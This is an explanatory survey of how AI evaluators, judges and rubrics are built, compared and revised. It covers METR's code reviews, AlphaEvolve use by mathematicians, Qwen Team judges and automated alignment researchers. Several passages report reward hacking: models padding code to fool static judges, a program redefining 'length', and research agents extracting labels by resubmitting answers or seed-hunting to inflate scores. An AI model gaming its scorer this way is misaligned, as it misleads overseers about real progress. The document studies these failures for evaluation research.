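In training, models also learned to exploit the team's static judges for web pages by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that scores recordings of the page in use, after a model plans clicks and entries and a browser carries them out. Models trained on this judge's scores did better on test tasks, and their code length stayed stable. The paper concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, so developers must keep improving the evaluator alongside the agent.

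The measured benefit of continually revising an evaluator can be small. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), the agent and its evaluator both change over time. Freezing the evaluator's instructions, rubrics and stored procedures lowered the average score on AutomationBench, one of the paper's benchmarks, by 1.6 percentage points. Preventing the evaluator from making new inspections of the work lowered the score by 2.7 points.

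#### Comparing scores from different evaluators

Revising the evaluator makes earlier and later scores hard to compare. If an agent scored 70% in March and its successor scored 72% in June under a stricter evaluator, the two-point difference would not be a reliable measure of improvement.

A fixed reference set separates changes in the agent from changes in the evaluator. One part of the set is finished work that people have already graded, such as 60 good programs and 40 bad ones. If the March evaluator passed 58 of the good programs and 14 of the bad, and the June evaluator passes 57 and 4, the June evaluator is stricter mainly because it rejects more bad work. The other part is tasks for the agents. If the March agent is rerun on these tasks and scores 61% under the June evaluator, while the June agent scores 72%, the real improvement is 11 points.

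The Qwen Team used finished work in this way to compare five versions of the instructions for a judge that inspects whole software projects. The reference set had up to four programs for each of 104 tasks, each program scored by a fixed test suite. The team added instructions as it found faults. The judge had been reading code without running it, testing single functions but never the whole program, and sometimes repairing the code before grading it. The share of tasks on which the judge picked the best program rose from 57.9% with the first version to 67.4% with the fourth. It fell to 59.6% with the fifth version, which had the most detailed rules, a drop the team could easily have missed without the reference set.

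Some of these differences may be noise. In another comparison, the paper reports 62.6% for the fourth version, apparently with the same judge model. The fourth version also did slightly worse than the first on a second measure, how far its chosen program fell short of the best one on average.

Wahi also found that more detailed instructions didn't reliably help. Over four rounds of changes to a code judge's rubric and instructions, the judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings never rose above its initial 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is only five more matches out of 54, and a model had produced most of the reference ratings.

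Reference grades can also guide how rubrics are revised. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) alternates between training a model that writes rubrics and training the model that the rubrics score. It rewards rubrics that give the current answers different scores, but a rubric could do this equally well by ranking the worst answers first. The method therefore also uses a set of answers with a known ranking to keep the rubrics favoring better answers. In *SkillCoach* (2026), revising the rubrics raised their agreement with people's decisions to accept or reject an agent's work, from 82% to 96%.

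Like other held-out data, the reference set becomes less reliable if a developer uses it to choose among many versions of a judge. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that keeping an audit hidden doesn't justify using it repeatedly, and that anyone who does so needs a separate reason to believe its results are still valid.

A reference set can also become too easy. Once every new agent solves all its tasks, the developer can still use it to detect regressions but not improvements. The developer then has to add harder tasks, and should run at least one agent on both the old and new sets to link the two series of scores.

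## Tasks whose goal cannot be fully specified in advance

The safeguards in the last section depend on someone already being able to tell good work from bad, at least on a reference set. For many tasks, nobody can fully write down the difference before starting.

### Four reasons a task resists automatic scoring

- *The goal becomes clear only during the work.* One mathematician who used AlphaEvolve deliberately gave it a rough description, because it was easier to see what the system guessed and then correct it.
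- *Quality is a matter of judgment.* People can see at a glance whether an animation on a web page feels natural, but they struggle to turn that into a rule.
- *The outcome arrives late.* Proposing a scientific hypothesis is easy, but testing it may take years, as the blogger NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, points out.
- *Important requirements are unstated.* A software project may expect documentation with every new function, although the request for the function doesn't mention it.

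These problems need different remedies. Someone who notices a missing requirement can write it down immediately, but better instructions won't make a late result arrive sooner. One task can also have all four problems. If the programmer asked for a booking page that her customers enjoy using, she would probably change her mind when she saw the first drafts, and she might wait months to learn whether bookings had gone up.

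### Code that passes its tests and fails review

METR has twice had people review code that had also been tested automatically. In *Research Update Towards Reconciling Slowdown with Time Horizons* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to be accepted into the projects.

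Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting problems. One task's description gave the new function's name and arguments and explained how it should treat emoji, but didn't mention the documentation or tests that the project expects. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing solution, about a third of the time the whole task had taken the original developers.

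Solutions that passed the tests had problems with these other requirements about as often as solutions that failed. With only four passing solutions, though, a difference would have been hard to detect.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used a larger sample and better-qualified reviewers. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

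METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the share of tasks with an acceptable change was still 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, compared with 35 points before it. These figures imply that the maintainers would have accepted roughly 40% of the agents' changes that passed.

Some rejections were for poor code quality. In others, the maintainers found that the change broke other code or didn't fix the original problem, so the tests had simply missed functional errors. The maintainers also often disagreed with their projects' earlier decisions, as the 68% figure shows, which limits how closely any evaluator could match them.

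METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no reviewer feedback, and better instructions could probably fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. But a loop that optimises only for passing the tests would have no signal to fix poor documentation, however many rounds it ran.

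### Eleven mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

Mathematics seems like an easier case because people can state many mathematical aims exactly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how 11 university mathematicians used AlphaEvolve when Google DeepMind gave them access for three months. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each, on research problems they chose themselves, and published several papers on the results.

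A clear goal doesn't settle how the evaluator should score attempts. One participant wanted to cut every edge of a geometric object with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. The search quickly found the easy solutions and then stalled, because the score gave no credit for getting close to a better one. The participant asked for partial credit but worried that cutting 99% of the edges was a very different problem from cutting them all. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge.

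A simple score of this kind, with lower values better, would be

cost = number of hyperplanes + 10 × number of missed edges

A complete solution with six hyperplanes scores 6, where lower is better. Five hyperplanes that miss one edge score 15, and five that miss 40 edges score 405. No incomplete solution can beat the complete one, but the search can now rank incomplete solutions by how close they are to working. This changes the evaluator but not the mathematical aim.

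Some gains in score were meaningless. For example, one program created a new kind of list and redefined "length" for it. Users also had to work out whether small improvements came from rounding error or luck. One participant said that when a run seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating.

The paper uses the term *intentmaking* for how participants discover, define and refine a goal by using the system and seeing what it does. Users alternate between this and *sensemaking*, or working out what the results show. The paper charts one participant's work on a matrix problem. The participant began with short runs and kept changing the set-up before starting runs that lasted for days. AlphaEvolve's automated loop therefore ran inside a slower loop in which a person revised the objective.

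The interface was meant to reduce the effort and computation needed for each round of the slower loop. An assistant turned a short description into a full problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator, and usually added code to draw the results. Users could try the evaluator on a small test before starting a search that might need thousands of model calls. Another agent checked the set-up for known ways to cheat.

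During a search, users mostly looked at the score chart and the mathematical objects, or pictures of them, rather than the code, since a program could be more than 1,000 lines long. They found the check for cheating useful, but new hacks still appeared. They also had trouble telling their many experiments apart. When a user asked the assistant to change one function in the evaluator, it sometimes damaged the rest.

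The study can't show how much the interface helped, because it had no comparison group and the people who ran it had built the interface. The participants had no strict limits on computing, so they could restart often. The evidence that participants needed to rewrite their evaluators is stronger, since it comes from interviews, messages and records of the experiments.

### Substitutes for tests

The Qwen Team tried three other sources of feedback for work that tests cover poorly.

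#### A judge that operates the page

*The Verification Horizon* describes an interactive judge that the team built after models learned to exploit its static judges. First, a model reads the rubric and information about the page's structure, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicks, key presses and form entries. A browser then carries them out and records the screen. Finally, a judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the rubric.

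The team used this judge to select from four attempts at each task, then fine-tuned a model on the selected pages. The model's score on a human-rated benchmark rose from 78 to 84. But the team reported no comparison with a model fine-tuned on randomly selected pages, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training itself.

The judge's main weakness is that it plans every action before seeing any results. If the first click opens an unexpected window, the later clicks may miss their targets. The team chose this design because choosing actions one at a time would cost more and could compound mistakes. The paper also acknowledges that current evaluators struggle to assess how natural an animation feels or how polished a design looks.

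#### Users' reactions

The person who set a task can judge the result well but rarely gives it a score. The Qwen Team therefore analysed 125,528 trajectories in which senior engineers at the company worked with a coding assistant. A judge model labelled each user reply as positive, negative or neutral. A user who writes "no, revert it" is clearly unhappy, and one who asks for the same thing again in different words probably is too. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative, 3.5% positive and the rest neutral.

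Each stretch of the assistant's work received the label of the user's reaction to it. For a stretch S, the training program calculated

r(S) = the sum over tokens in S of [log π(token) − log π₀(token)]

where π is the token's probability under the model being trained and π₀ is its probability under the original model. A positive r(S) means that the model has become more likely to write that stretch. Training pushed r up for stretches that users liked and down for those they disliked, and the push was strongest when r was close to its running average. For neutral stretches, the model simply learned to imitate the text.

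This method raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% when the model imitated everything equally. On one of the company's internal benchmarks, the rate rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Simply leaving out the disliked stretches produced worse results than imitating everything, probably because those stretches still contained useful work.

Users' reactions cover only what users notice at the time. The programmer would have accepted her date parser and moved on, and her next message would have counted as neutral or even positive. Customers would have told her later about the wrong months. The labels also depend on how a judge model classifies each reply. Most of the benchmarks measured bug fixing, so the results show that users' reactions contain useful information about code, but not that the trained model satisfied users better on open-ended work.

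#### An agent that inspects the whole program

The Qwen Team grades whole software projects with an agent that turns the specification into a checklist, inspects the code, and writes and runs its own tests. The agent then reports the share of checklist items that passed and an overall score. It picked the best of up to four programs on 70.4% of tasks when it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and on 54.5% when it ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

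A high score from this evaluator doesn't guarantee a working program. Its instructions define an overall score of 8 or more as passing quality. Opus 4.7 gave such scores to 139 programs, but those programs averaged 0.615 out of 1 on the original projects' tests. The 30 programs it scored 10 averaged 0.721.

Using the scores to select training data helped modestly. A model trained on 9,139 approved trajectories scored 23.5, while one trained on the same number of random trajectories scored 21.6. A model trained for longer on all 19,050 trajectories, with no selection by the agent, scored 24.8.

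The team validated the evaluator by measuring the agent's agreement with existing test suites, but the reason to use an agent is that such tests are often missing or incomplete. Agreement with the tests can't show whether the agent notices what they leave out.

Shi and colleagues had agents attempt 129 tasks reconstructed from real users' requests, then revise their work using feedback from their rubric-based judge. Scores rose by an average of 10 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and harness. The gain shows that agents can act on this kind of feedback, but it is weaker evidence that users would prefer the revised work, because the same rubric guided the revisions and scored the results.

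### Automated research against a score

In research, the outcome that matters is often known too late to guide a feedback loop. For example, alignment researchers want to know how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, but they can't test this directly until such systems exist. Instead, they run a smaller experiment in which a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from the labels.

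In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on Claude agents that searched for better ways to do this. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's labels has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.75.

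Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23 on a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was within the noise. They suspect they implemented it poorly, and they didn't try the best method on that model.

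The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked and see the score each time, so some agents worked out the correct labels for the examples they were least sure of by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. The 0.97 figure is therefore probably too high, although the successful transfers to other data show that at least some of the improvement was real. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

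A second project used several benchmarks for each problem. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. Three to five benchmarks measured each kind. For each benchmark b, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

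closed(b) = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It then combined these values with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by improving results on only the easiest benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

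For all ten kinds of behaviour, the leading method improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When agents optimised just one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. The agents also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Having several benchmarks made cheating harder, but agents still tried. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. It also says that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training. People still had to decide which behaviours mattered and find valid ways to measure them before the agents could start.

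### The dispute over checking and producing

How far automated loops can go depends partly on how many tasks people can make checkable. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Karpathy similarly calls verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn to do well.

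NOTA6's summary of the essay lists five conditions for an easily checked task: the answer is objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with real quality, and the score can rank answers by quality. Wei also points out that preparation, such as writing tests for a programming problem, can make a task easier to check.

The evidence supports Wei's prediction where the score covers nearly the whole goal. Agents have rebuilt large programs in MirrorCode, where the new program only has to match the original, and the automated researchers made fast progress once they had a score to raise. The difficult condition is that the score must track real quality, even after a model has trained on it. Software tests often meet the other conditions but fail this one, as METR's reviews and the memorised answers in SpecBench show. If "easy to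 check" includes this condition, Wei's prediction is plausible but covers far fewer tasks than it first appears. The claim that ease of training is *proportional* to ease of checking is hard to test because neither has a common measure.

The Qwen Team argues that coding agents no longer have difficulty producing sophisticated solutions, and that checking them reliably is now the harder part. This is too strong as a general claim. On MirrorCode's largest tasks, an agent may work for days on a program whose output is relatively simple to compare with the original program's. The Qwen Team's paper also doesn't measure the difficulty of producing and checking solutions on the same tasks.

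The claim is much stronger for evaluators used in training. An evaluator has to correctly judge every program the agent might produce, including those that exploit its mistakes, while the agent needs to find only one program that works. The unforeseen hacks in the alignment experiments are good evidence that this is hard.

The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, under which no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. But the theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular program, especially one that comes with a proof.

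One reply to both sides is that people or agents can break open-ended tasks into parts that are easy to check. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* notes that checks can exist at several levels of a problem, including its subproblems, and suggests that an agent could create such checks as it works.

*Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* (Kenny, 2026) describes a practical version. In each round, the agent sends a realistic request through the product and looks for the largest shortcoming. It fixes the shortcoming, adds a permanent test for it and sends the same request again. The agent may add tests but not weaken existing ones. Kenny warns that tests protect only what the developers already know, so a person still writes or approves the requests.

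This approach suits many of the unstated requirements that METR found. A program can check formatting, and a judge model can check whether documentation exists and matches the code. The Qwen Team's results offer some support. With Opus 4.7 as the evaluator, the share of checklist items passed had a correlation of 0.66 with the projects' tests, compared with 0.71 for the overall score. Breaking the work into items therefore lost little information, but the tests are also a list of small checks, which may have favoured the checklist.

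SpecBench provides the main evidence against relying on separate checks. Many of its programs had features that worked alone but failed when combined, and adding tests of combinations only sometimes helped. Separate checks also require someone to know what needs checking, and the mathematicians discovered that some requirements were missing only when a program exploited the omission. Outcomes that arrive late are even harder to break into separate checks, because a loop can check every calculation in a research project on the day it is done and still be unable to score the hypothesis for years.
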